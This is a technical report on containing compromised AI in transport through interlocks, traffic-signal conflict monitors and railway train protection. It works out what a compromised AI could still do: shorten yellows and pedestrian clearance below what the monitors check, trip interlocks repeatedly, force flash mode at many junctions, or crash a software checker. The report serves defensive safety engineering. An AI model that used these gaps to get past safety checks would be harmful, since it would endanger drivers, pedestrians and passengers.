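An interlock also needs a rule for when to return control. An unlatched interlock returns control to the main controller as soon as the vehicle is safe again, whereas a latched one keeps the backup in charge until some release condition is met. Unlatched interlocks suit an AI that makes occasional mistakes. If the AI is compromised, however, they give the attacker another attempt every few seconds, so where the vehicle can safely stay stopped, it is better to use a latched interlock that keeps the backup in charge until a person has investigated.

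### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines four levels. It sets separate targets for functions that have to act at most once a year and for those that have to act more often or continuously.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures |
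|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 per million hours to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 million hours to 1 per million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 million hours to 1 per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per billion hours to 1 per 100 million hours |

Kenexis explains that the required level depends on what other protections there are. Suppose a dangerous command arises once a year and the operator can tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. If the interlock is the only protection, it may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If another protection already stops nine in ten of those commands, the interlock may fail once in 500 demands, and SIL 2 is enough. The lower level is justified only if the two protections are independent.

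Suppose two protections each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, they fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million. Real equipment shares causes of failure, such as a flood in the cabinet or the same mistake by the same technician. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both protections. If *p* is the chance that each protection fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

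$$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Both protections fail together in about 5 of every 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both protections fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
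| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. A third identical protection, exposed to the same causes, would leave the risk at about 5 in 100,000. Reducing the shared causes from 5% to 1%, perhaps by using a different manufacturer and a separate power supply, would cut the risk by almost four-fifths. IEC (2003), a safety standard for process plants, has a separate clause on common-cause failures.

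### Why failure rates don't describe an attacker

These calculations treat failures as chance events. That is reasonable for relays that wear out, but less so for software, which does the same thing whenever the conditions are the same. TR 5469 calls a failure systematic if it follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can remove. An exploitable flaw causes failures of this kind. For example, if a certain message switches an interlock off, the interlock will fail every time somebody sends that message, even if it has always worked before.

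An attacker who knows about the flaw in effect sets *p* to 1. If both protections run the same software, *β* is also 1, and the one-in-a-million failure of both becomes certain. The likelihood of such an attack can't be estimated from failure records.

A compromised AI can also make a sound interlock less effective by constantly sending it dangerous commands. Suppose an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands and faces one dangerous command every ten years. On average, one such command should get through every 10,000 years. If technicians test the interlock once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average before they find it, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of being broken means one hidden fault about every 500 years. An AI that sent the dangerous command every minute would exploit that fault almost as soon as it appeared. The expected time before a dangerous command gets through would fall from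 10,000 years to about 500, without any tampering. Staff ought to notice an interlock that trips every minute long before then, provided it reports its trips somewhere the attacker can't delete them.

Developers who claim a high integrity level have to specify, review and test the design more rigorously, which still helps against attackers by removing some flaws they might have used. Showing that attackers can't reach the remaining flaws requires a security assessment.

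### Standards for AI and functional safety

The established standards were not written for trained models. CISA and its partners warn operators that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. TR 5469 notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

The technical report sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The transport examples below are illustrations.

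| Usage level | Role of the AI | Transport example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A model decides whether the road ahead is clear and releases the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses a worn brake sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system | A model suggests test cases |
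| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI driver makes emergency braking more or less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A timetable planner on a separate network |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs extra methods. When TR 5469 came out in January 2024, no known set of methods could reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall in Class II or III. Except at level D, the AI may learn only during development.

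An attack can change a system's usage level. The timetable planner is at level D only while it is separated from the safety function. If an intruder finds a path between them, the planner moves to level C or worse, even though no one has updated the safety case.

ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, because existing safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, according to BSI, the British standards body. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is drafting it. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, a non-AI safety function that guards an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The airport shuttle is an example of the second. Part 3 will give examples and discuss how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on its committee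 draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

Carmakers already have their own guidance, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that cause harm without any fault because they aren't good enough for the situation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error limits for the AI. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

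A new China-led international project is meant to supply such numbers. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. Even SIL 1 allows only a tenth of that rate in continuous use. Hobbs and colleagues put the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation at one in a billion flight hours. The comparison is rough because not every AI failure is dangerous, but a component that fails once in 10,000 hours needs something else to catch its dangerous failures. The project also plans several kinds of redundancy.

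### Should the interlock itself contain AI?

One argument for putting AI inside the interlock is that a simple interlock may never receive the information it needs to prevent some harms, such as hitting a pedestrian. A relay cannot identify a child on the road, but a trained model working from a camera could. Simple limits can also be so strict that they cancel the benefit of the AI they guard. TR 5469 warns that an AI constrained this way may end up behaving just like the limiter.

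Splitting the requirement between several components may also help. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes how ISO 26262 lets designers meet a demanding safety requirement with redundant parts that each meet a lower one. Two different models, with different sensors and training data, might together meet a requirement that neither could meet alone, but only if they are independent.

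Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, went further by allowing the backup controller to be a neural network. Engineers normally have to prove a backup safe before they install it, but this design checks the backup's commands while the system is running. The researchers proved the architecture safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The result supports using AI to propose an escape maneuver, but safety still comes from the checks, which are not a trained model.

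One argument against using an AI model in the interlock is that attackers can exploit the way models fail. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and that tiny changes to an input can cause this. An attacker can search for those changes. A model also adds training data, a model file and updates to the part of the system that most needs to resist tampering.

Independence is also difficult to show. TR 5469 permits a monitor built with AI, but the monitor's developers have to justify how independent it is of the AI it watches. One technique in TR 5469 is to train a smaller network on the main model's outputs, which can help catch unusual inputs. But if an attacker has altered the main model, the smaller network may learn to accept the same bad behaviour.

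*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes the more conservative approach of placing a verifiable monitor around the AI, with explicit limits on the AI's behaviour and a switch to a safe state when the AI fails. The arguments for AI in the interlock mostly concern recognising danger, and the arguments against mostly concern relying on a model to rule it out. A designer can address both by letting a trained model request a stop but never cancel one. On the airport shuttle, a camera model could apply the brakes when it detected a pedestrian, while the simple device still independently kept the shuttle from hitting the barrier. An attacker who compromised the camera model could stop the shuttle or prevent the model from detecting pedestrians, but could not drive the shuttle into the barrier.

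## Conflict monitors at road junctions

The airport shuttle's brake device is a hypothetical interlock, but road junctions have had real ones for decades. The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet is a good test of two premises of the containment argument, recognition and coverage. It reliably recognises a forbidden combination of lights, but its coverage is narrow because signals can cause harm without showing one.

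### From conflicting greens to flashing lights

Three American associations, representing state highway officials, transport engineers and electrical manufacturers, jointly write a standard for signal cabinets. The monitor in AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working-group draft, operates as follows:

1. The controller tells a switch pack, a set of electronic switches, which lamps to power.
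2. The switch pack measures the voltage on the wire to each lamp, at least 1,920 times a second, and reports to the monitor.
3. The monitor counts a movement as active if its green, yellow or walk signal has power.
4. It checks each pair of active movements against a table of permitted pairs, which engineers store on a removable memory key.
5. If a forbidden pair stays active for half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lights flash.
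6. The lights keep flashing until someone presses the reset button on the monitor or uses a wired test input. A power cut does not clear the fault.

The monitor also checks for several other faults. Where the table gives two times, the monitor may react at any point between them.

| Fault | Must not react | Must react |
|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting movements are active | Under 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds or more |
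| One signal shows two colours | Under 0.2 seconds | 0.45 seconds or more |
| A signal shows no light at all | Under 1.2 seconds | 1.5 seconds or more |
| The lights differ from what the controller reports | Under 1.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds or more |
| Yellow is too short | Yellow lasts 2.7 seconds or more | Yellow lasts under 2.7 seconds |
| A conflicting green follows too soon | Yellow and red together last 2.7 seconds or more | They last under 2.7 seconds |
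| The controller stops communicating | Silence of up to 0.6 seconds | Silence of over 0.6 seconds |

The 2.7-second limits have a tolerance of 0.1 seconds. The first two times in a day that the controller stops sending messages, the monitor can return control to it once they resume. The third time, the lights keep flashing until somebody resets the monitor or its power fails.

In a specification for an older type of monitor, the City of Winnipeg asked for a reaction to conflicting voltages within 200 to 250 milliseconds, whereas California allowed up to 500. Winnipeg's signals flash 100 times a minute, so each flash lasts 300 milliseconds, and a slower monitor could miss a conflict between flashing lights.

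California's transport department (Caltrans) requires this kind of monitor in its new cabinets. Its *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (2025) call for the model described in the cabinet standard, with a spare memory key in the cabinet drawer. In the state's manual on traffic-control devices, Caltrans (2026) also requires every signal to have an independent flasher that both a manual switch and a conflict monitor circuit can start. According to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, a malfunction in Texas should make every approach flash red, while some other junctions flash yellow on the main road and red on the side road.

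### Can the monitor recognise a conflict?

A conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it responds to a forbidden green in the same way whether the cause is a loose wire, a software bug or an attacker. It needs no trustworthy information about traffic. A compromised AI can work from false vehicle counts, and a compromised controller can report lights that it isn't showing, but false counts and reports don't change the voltages.

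The comparison with the controller's own report is less useful against an attacker. It can reveal a stuck switch or a wiring fault, but a compromised controller could run a bad timing and report it accurately, so the two records would match.

The monitor's ability to recognize a conflict also depends on its table being correct. Engineers have to include every signal, and they can turn off many of the monitor's checks for individual signals. Eberle Design, which makes these monitors, warns in a manual that the controller must verify that the monitor covers every signal the controller is driving. That check is unreliable if the controller is compromised, although the attacker would benefit only if the city had already left a signal out.

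Some signals may have no conflict monitor. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, interpreted the 2009 edition of the national manual to mean that temporary and portable signals should have one, but that a highway agency could omit it based on an engineering study or engineering judgment.

### Michigan in 2014

The best evidence of how monitors limit an attacker comes from a real network in Michigan. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes a road agency's network of just under a hundred signals linked by radio. The radio traffic was unencrypted and the equipment still had its factory passwords. With the agency's cooperation, the researchers took control of a working junction and changed its lights on command. Someone who got into the network at one point could send commands to any junction on it.

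These cabinets had a malfunction management unit, a more advanced conflict monitor that also communicates with other equipment, according to the U.S. Access Board. Technicians had set its table of permitted pairs by wiring the permitted movements together on a circuit board, so nobody could change the table over the network. Ghena and colleagues reported that the unit would take over in any attack that produced conflicting greens or yellows, or too short a yellow or red. They assumed that attackers had only remote access; an attacker who could open the cabinet could remove this protection.

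Despite the monitor, an attacker could still keep all approaches red, make greens too short to clear a queue, or turn lights green along their own route. Changing the timing of many junctions relative to one another would be harder to notice and could be costly. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study which estimated that retiming 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year, or about $20,000 per junction. Deliberately bad timing could presumably cost more, since Boston's existing timings were at least intended to work well.

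An attacker could also use the monitor to cause disruption. A remote attempt to show conflicting greens makes the monitor set the lights flashing, but a technician has to visit the cabinet to reset them. Suppose an attacker did this at 100 junctions and the city had five technicians who each needed an hour per junction, including travel. Restoring the signals would take 20 hours, and the attacker could trigger the monitors again unless the agency had disconnected the network.

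The Michigan system did not use AI, and much about the security of signal networks may have changed since 2014. But the distinction between commands that a monitor blocks and those that pass its checks still applies.

### Is congestion all that remains?

Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018) assume in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* that hardware failsafes, such as conflict monitors, prevent an attacker from directly causing accidents, so the attacker aims to cause congestion instead. They cite a 2006 strike by Los Angeles traffic engineers, during which two employees allegedly reprogrammed the lights at four junctions so that busy approaches had long reds, and traffic backed up into the airport.

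Laszka and colleagues model the contest as a game with three stages. The operator first decides how sensitive its attack detectors should be, since sensitive detectors catch attacks sooner but waste staff time on false alarms. The attacker then takes over a limited number of junctions and changes how they divide green time. Once the operator detects the attack, it retimes the junctions it still controls. The attacker's gain is

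$$G = (T_A - T)\,\Delta_D + (T_M - T)\,\Delta_M$$

where *T* is normal congestion, *T_A* is congestion under attack, *T_M* is congestion after the operator has retimed the other junctions, *Δ_D* is the time until detection and *Δ_M* is the time from then until traffic control is back to normal.

Suppose a city's vehicles normally spend a combined 1,000 hours on the road each hour. An attack raises this to 1,600, and retiming brings it down to 1,200. If the operator detects the attack after half an hour and needs four more hours to regain the junctions, the attacker's gain is 600 × 0.5 + 200 × 4 = 1,100 vehicle-hours. Of these, 800 come after detection, so faster repairs would help more here than a better detector.

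The model represents the monitor as a rule that each junction's shares of traffic must add up to 1. An attacker can give an empty road 90% and a busy one 10%, but can't give both 100%. The rule also prevents an attacker from keeping every approach on red, because the shares would then add up to zero. Real monitors allow an all-red junction, as the Michigan study noted, so the model understates what an attacker could do.

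More importantly, the assumption about accidents is too strong. The standard uses the same minimum yellow of 2.7 seconds on every road, but drivers need more warning at higher speeds. A driver who is too close to stop when the light changes needs up to

$$t = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds to reach the stop line, where *t_r* is reaction time, *v* is speed and *a* is the rate of braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a one-second reaction and braking at 3 metres per second squared, that is 1 + 20/6 = 4.3 seconds. If an attacker cut the yellow to 2.7 seconds, this driver would reach the junction 1.6 seconds after the light turned red. The other street could already be green, because the monitor requires only 2.7 seconds of yellow and red combined. With the same braking and reaction time, 2.7 seconds is enough only at speeds up to about 37 km/h.

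An attacker who can change the yellow light may be able to cause a crash without triggering the conflict monitor. Drivers waiting at the other light would usually take a moment to set off, but a driver already approaching a light that has just turned green might not slow down. This is an inference from the standard's limits, and nobody appears to have tested it on a street.

### Seventeen flaws in three controllers

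Whether an attacker could change such timings depends on the controller's software. In November 2026, Gao and Liu reported 17 flaws in three programs whose source code is public. Open Controller ran in street trials in Helsinki, and SCOPE, which the US Department of Transportation funded, ran in Orlando. The third, openTLC, is written in Python.

Eight of the flaws were in Open Controller, seven in SCOPE and two in openTLC. The table lists 12 of them. The other five concern SCOPE's second controller, which is supposed to check the first.

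| Effect | Controller | Access needed | With the researchers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider could stop the controller or command the lights | Open Controller | Network, no login | Separate permissions blocked the commands |
| Green turned straight to red after a restart | Open Controller | Network, no login | The green continued in all 10 runs |
| The controller skipped yellow | SCOPE | Network, no login | A safe default restored the yellow |
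| Pedestrian time fell from 10 seconds to 5 | SCOPE | Network, no login | All 3 runs gave 10 seconds |
| An invalid vehicle count shut the controller down | Open Controller | Detector messages | It kept running |
| A conflicting green came too soon, once overlapping the previous one | Open Controller | Detector messages | It applied the right clearance time |
| A phase went 600 seconds without a green | Open Controller | Detector messages | It got a green after 28 seconds |
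| The controller stuck in one phase | Open Controller | Detector messages | It moved on |
| A gap between greens lasted 7.1 seconds instead of 8 | Open Controller | None, ordinary operation | It timed the gap from the right moment |
| Conflicting greens appeared at startup | Open Controller | None, ordinary operation | They disappeared |
| Gaps between greens were too short 54 times | openTLC | None, ordinary operation | No short gaps in 20,000 steps |
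| Three pairs of crossing movements had green together | openTLC | None, ordinary operation | The overlaps disappeared |

Two of the four flaws that attackers could exploit without logging in were in Open Controller, where the test setup had no access controls on its messages. Adding a login would not fix the restart flaw, because a green light also turns straight to red when an authorised engineer stops and restarts the controller.

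None of the three controllers relies on a trained model, but a camera that counts vehicles with one would need permission to send detector messages. An attacker who compromised the camera might then be able to shut down the controller or keep side-street traffic waiting, without logging in to the controller. This is an inference from the access Gao and Liu describe, as they did not test it with an AI camera.

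The researchers found three of the flaws, including the shortened pedestrian time and the restart problem, with TrafficVET, a testing tool they built. It generates inputs from a controller's own settings and checks the resulting lights against separate safety rules. A city could use the same approach before letting an AI component send anything to a controller. The fixes in the table are the researchers' own patches, which worked in the laboratory. The researchers planned to share them with the software's maintainers, but cities may not have installed them.

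The findings are also limited as evidence about ordinary streets. Three publicly available programs are a small sample, and commercial controllers may have fewer or different flaws. The tests did not include the monitors in signal cabinets, which might have caught some of the dangerous outputs.

Under the US cabinet standard, a monitor should react to a missing yellow, to conflicting greens that last half a second and to a controller that has shut down. It should not react to the 7.1-second gap, which is well above its minimum, or to the 600-second wait. Both conclusions are inferences from the standard.

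The openTLC overlaps are harder to judge. They occurred because the list of conflicting movements left out three pairs whose paths cross. If an engineer used the same incomplete list to program the monitor's memory key, the monitor would also permit those three pairs. That would be a common-cause failure even though the controller and the monitor shared no hardware or software. To avoid it, a second engineer could use a plan of the junction to work out the monitor's table independently.

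### SCOPE's software cross-check

SCOPE has its own software check. Its primary controller runs the lights, while a secondary controller follows along and compares results. The two are written in different programming languages, which makes them less likely to contain the same mistake. Gao and Liu describe the secondary controller as the software counterpart of a cabinet monitor, and found that it failed in three ways.

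SCOPE runs two sequences of phases, called rings, side by side. In an isolated test, the primary had red in one ring and green in the other, while the secondary had red in both. The secondary should have rejected this mismatch, but it accepted it because its check of the second ring compared the wrong data.

The two controllers also started out of sync. In a run where the lights responded to traffic, they differed in phase or colour in all 83 samples that the researchers could match by time, yet the primary kept reporting that its state was valid. In a run with fixed timings, they differed in 55 of 86 samples. The researchers' correction for this is only partial, though it turned all the lights red in tests with deliberately mismatched states.

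The most serious failure occurred when Gao and Liu shut down the secondary, which served as the checker. The primary kept its green light and still reported a valid state. With their fix, the primary recorded the lost connection and turned every light red.

The other two flaws were memory errors in the secondary, one of which crashed it in an isolated test. An attacker with local engineering access might be able to use that crash to remove the check while the primary kept running. The researchers demonstrated the two halves of this sequence separately and inferring that they would work together goes beyond those tests.

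The cabinet standard handles the loss of a component more cautiously than SCOPE did. If the controller stops sending messages, the monitor makes the lights flash. If the monitor's own processor stops for half a second, an independent circuit does the same. When SCOPE lost its secondary, the primary kept running unchecked, so traffic continued without the protection.

### Which outputs would a monitor catch?

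The next table applies the cabinet standard to outputs an attacker might want. It assumes the city has programmed the memory key correctly and left all the checks on.

| Output | Would the monitor make the lights flash? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing streets have green together | Yes, within half a second | Stated in the standard |
| Yellow is missing or lasts under 2.7 seconds | Yes | Stated in the standard |
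| Yellow lasts 2.7 seconds on a fast road | No | Inference from the fixed minimum |
| Pedestrians get too little time to cross | No, unless the walk signal overlaps a conflicting green or one follows it within 2.7 seconds | Inference: the standard describes no check on crossing time |
| One movement never gets a green | No, because a steady red is a valid signal | Inference |
| Every approach stays red | No | Reported by Ghena and colleagues |
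| Signals across the city are badly timed | No, because each monitor covers one junction | Inference, consistent with Ghena and colleagues |
| The controller keeps attempting conflicting greens | Yes, but the flashing may be what the attacker wants | Reported by Ghena and colleagues |

Too little pedestrian time is the most worrying of the outputs that a conflict monitor misses. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs ten seconds to cross a 12-metre road. If they step off the kerb just as the walk signal ends and a conflicting green follows 2.7 seconds later, they will have covered only about 3 metres. Drivers at the front of the queue would probably see them, but a driver approaching in another lane might not. The flaw in SCOPE shows that at least one controller accepted a setting that removed the whole clearance period, leaving only the walk time.

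Conflict monitors therefore guard against collisions that require conflicting greens or a missing yellow, but not against delays, crossing times that are too short for pedestrians, or yellows that pass the monitor's check but are too short for the road.

### What a compromised signal AI could still do

The harm an attacker could do through an AI component depends on what the component may change. Suppose the AI only chooses which phase comes next, and a sound controller sets the yellow and pedestrian times from its own stored values. The attacker could still leave a side street on red, give long greens to empty roads or make people wait so long to cross that some walk against the signal. If the AI runs many junctions, the attacker could also time neighbouring lights so that cars meet one red after another.

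An AI that can also change the controller's timing settings is considerably more dangerous, because it could shorten yellow lights and pedestrian clearance times without triggering the monitor. Cities have little reason to give an AI this access. The proper yellow time depends mainly on the road's speed and slope, and the clearance time depends on the width of the crossing, none of which changes from minute to minute. Engineers can set these values at the cabinet and prevent the AI from changing them. Changing the monitor to enforce a separate minimum for each road would add protection if the controller were compromised.

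A cabinet could protect the neglected side street in a similar way, by forcing a green after a maximum wait regardless of the AI's choice. That rule would need to run outside the AI's software and use a push button or detector that the attacker could not disable. It would not fix bad timing across a city, where the whole network might jam even if every junction stays within its own limits.

Someone has to compare traffic at different junctions to notice that. Laszka and colleagues propose a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and alerts staff when readings depart from it. The jam would keep growing until staff decided the alarm was real and disconnected the AI from the signals.

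## Interlocking and automatic train protection on railways

Railway protection needs data on where the trains are and what limits apply, whereas a conflict monitor only has to measure the voltage on the lamp wires. Track equipment measures some of this data, but other computers supply the rest. The interlock's inputs may therefore be untrustworthy, which makes railways a harder test of the recognition premise.

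### How an interlocking locks a route

Suppose a signaller wants to send a train out of a platform and across another track to reach the main line:

1. The signaller, or route-setting software, requests a route from one signal to the next.
2. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use, that the track along the route is clear and that the points are free to move.
3. It moves the points, waits for contacts beside the rails to confirm their position, and locks them. It may also lock points on neighbouring tracks that could let another train run into the side of this one.
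4. The signal clears. If the points later stop reporting their position, the signal goes back to red.
5. As the train moves along, the interlocking releases the track behind it for other trains.

If the signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, the signal returns to red at once, but the interlocking keeps the points locked until the train has had time to stop. Without that delay, someone could move the points just as the train reached them.

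Many railways detect trains with track circuits, which pass a small current along the rails. A train's wheels divert the current, and the interlocking treats that section as occupied. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so most faults make empty track look occupied. (Rust or leaves on the rails can have the opposite effect by insulating the wheels.)

If an attacker compromised an AI dispatching aid that could request routes by itself, the interlocking would still reject conflicting routes. But the AI could request routes that are safe but useless. On a single-track line, for example, it could bring trains from opposite directions up to the same stretch with nowhere to pass each other, and staff would have to back one of them out.

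### Movement authority and train protection

A red signal stops a train only if the driver obeys it. Automatic train protection enforces the stopping limit by braking the train. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a movement authority sets this limit. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), defines a movement authority as permission to travel along a specified part of the railway.

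At ETCS Level 2, the version used on the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer called the radio block centre receives the available routes from the interlocking and sends each train a movement authority by radio, along with speed limits and gradients. Equipment on the train tracks its position, using beacons between the rails to correct errors. The equipment works backwards from the end of the authority to calculate the maximum speed at each point, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down in time.

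The American equivalent is positive train control. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. By law it must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through a switch (the American term for points) left in the wrong position. On most freight lines it works alongside the existing signals. The locomotive carries a track database and receives movement limits and the state of signals and switches by radio.

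Many metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), which lets trains run closer together than older signalling does, since the older kind divides the line into fixed sections and admits one train to each. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), explains how the city's version of CBTC works. Trains report their position and speed by radio to a zone controller, which calculates a safe gap and sends each train its limit. The zone controller also keeps two trains from entering a crossover (a track linking two others) at once.

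### Why the driving system can have little safety responsibility

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train while automatic train protection supervises it, which is a form of runtime assurance. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from a group of railways that use ERTMS, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system". ATO may drive only where the European Train Control System (ETCS) guarantees safe movement, and ETCS or another safety system handles any safety task. ATO also takes train data from the ETCS equipment on board, so a compromised driving model is less able to corrupt the data that protection uses.

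Railways describe how much they have automated by grade of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Staff on board | What drives the train | What checks the track ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | The driver | The driver |
| GoA2 | Driver | ATO, once the driver starts it | The driver |
| GoA3 | Attendant | ATO | Sensors, unless the track is closed off |
| GoA4 | Nobody who can operate the train | ATO | Sensors, unless the track is closed off |

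EUG applies the same safety principle to all four grades of automation, although its members have agreed requirements for only the first two. The principle is in doubt for the driverless grades, GoA3 and GoA4. In *D8.3*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) analysed the hazards of a European design for these grades. The designers had assumed that the module that drives the train needed only Basic Integrity, the lowest and cheapest level of dependability. The safety team could not confirm that this was enough and warned that the design might have to change.

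Foreste and colleagues treat train protection as a complete and independent barrier against overspeeding. But besides controlling speed, the driving module checks whether the train may depart and stops it at the right place, and another module replaces the staff's response to incidents. A train that departs at a legal speed with someone caught in a door has not exceeded any limit that the European Train Control System (ETCS) enforces. They therefore consider other barriers, such as a door system that uses its own signals, including one from a speed sensor.

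Railways designed most of these barriers for trains with drivers. The analysis assumes that the barriers are fully independent of the automation, but an operator would still have to demonstrate this on a real train. An earlier project had identified some of the safety gaps, but its safety specialists had little contact with the designers, and the gaps remained in the later version.

### A driving AI that holds full power

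Suppose a trained model drives a train, and an attacker makes it hold full power at 160 km/h, the train's top speed. The distance the train needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* is the rate of braking. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, a 5-second delay uses up 222 metres. Braking at 0.7 metres per second squared takes another 1,411 metres. Protection must therefore act at least 1,630 metres or so before the limit.

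| Speed | Stopping distance at 0.7 m/s² | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s², as on slippery rails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 91 m | 111 m |
| 80 km/h | 464 m | 605 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,633 m | 2,198 m |

The model can't override the brakes, but it could work against them if the motors stayed on. If the motors reduced the braking rate by 0.1 m/s², the train would need about 1,870 metres to stop, so the protection system has to cut the power as well. A downhill slope of 1 in 100 has nearly the same effect, which is why ETCS needs gradient data. If that data wrongly showed level track, the train could run some 240 metres past its limit.

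If the data are trustworthy and the brakes work, interlocking and automatic train protection strongly limit what the attacker can do. The attacker could still delay the train, jolt passengers or make the train overshoot a platform within its movement authority.

### When a model looks for obstacles

Train protection systems generally cannot detect a car stuck on the line or a person on the track. Some level crossings have radar that keeps signals at red until the crossing is clear, but it covers only the crossing. Elsewhere, drivers have to watch for obstacles themselves. Automatic metros, which run in more than three dozen cities according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Automatic Train Operation*, mostly avoid the problem because their tracks are closed to outsiders. On main lines, full automation remains limited because of strict safety requirements and the complexity of open surroundings,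 according to *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment of Rail Vehicles* (Posner, Dazer and colleagues, 2026).

An AI that detects obstacles takes over a safety judgement that no conventional interlock checks. If it reports a clear track when a person is there, train protection will not brake, because the route is locked and the train is within the speed limit. The coverage premise therefore fails for collisions with people on the track.

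In a recent trial, a driverless train used a model to detect obstacles as it moved to storage tracks. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, reports that the model correctly identified people, trains, road vehicles and the buffers at the end of the track. The objects it missed were mostly in distant or crowded scenes, though it detected the most relevant obstacles in the operational tests. Many false alarms erred on the side of caution, such as those for people standing safely behind the platform line. The trial took place under controlled conditions and did not test deliberate interference.

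The stereo camera's distance errors stayed below roughly 10% up to 100 metres. With the brakes and delay in the earlier example, a train can stop within 100 metres only from about 32 km/h or less. If the obstacle is 10 metres closer than the camera indicates, the limit falls to about 30 km/h. These speeds suit a depot, but at 160 km/h a detector would have to find the obstacle more than 1.6 kilometres away, which a human driver often couldn't do either. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, an EU research summary, explains that this is why operators want detection beyond a train's stopping distance.

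*Beyond object identification* (2024), based on interviews with 33 train drivers, argues that AI research has concentrated on identifying objects and neglected how drivers judge the risk of hitting them. A driver entering a station, for example, passes many people but expects them to stay on the platform. The false alarms in the storage trial illustrate the difference between identifying an object and judging the risk of hitting it. A model that brakes for everyone near a platform will delay trains, but one that learns to ignore people there may fail to brake for someone about to fall.

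Developers also lack a settled way to prove that such a model is safe. The German project safe.trAIn (2025), on driverless regional trains, assumed that only machine learning could detect obstacles in open surroundings, and found no rail safety standard for AI perception. Europe's Rail's *D7.4* (2025) adds that developers lack enough representative data for training and testing. For a model that finds the track in camera images, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) lists inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical, and an attacker could make any of these problems worse.

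*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) proposes a certificate checker that accepts or rejects the signals an AI model detects. The checker can catch a signal that isn't there, but it can't catch a missed detection because it only examines what the model reports. For obstacles, a missed detection is the dangerous error.

A separate sensor would help more. In the storage trial, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was accurate to within 1 metre over the same range when the scene was static. A simple rule could apply the brakes whenever lidar detected something solid between the rails, regardless of the camera model's output. This would probably stop some trains needlessly, especially on curves, where the trial system misidentified trains on the next track as obstacles. Train protection could also enforce a low speed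 wherever only the AI is monitoring the track, which would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

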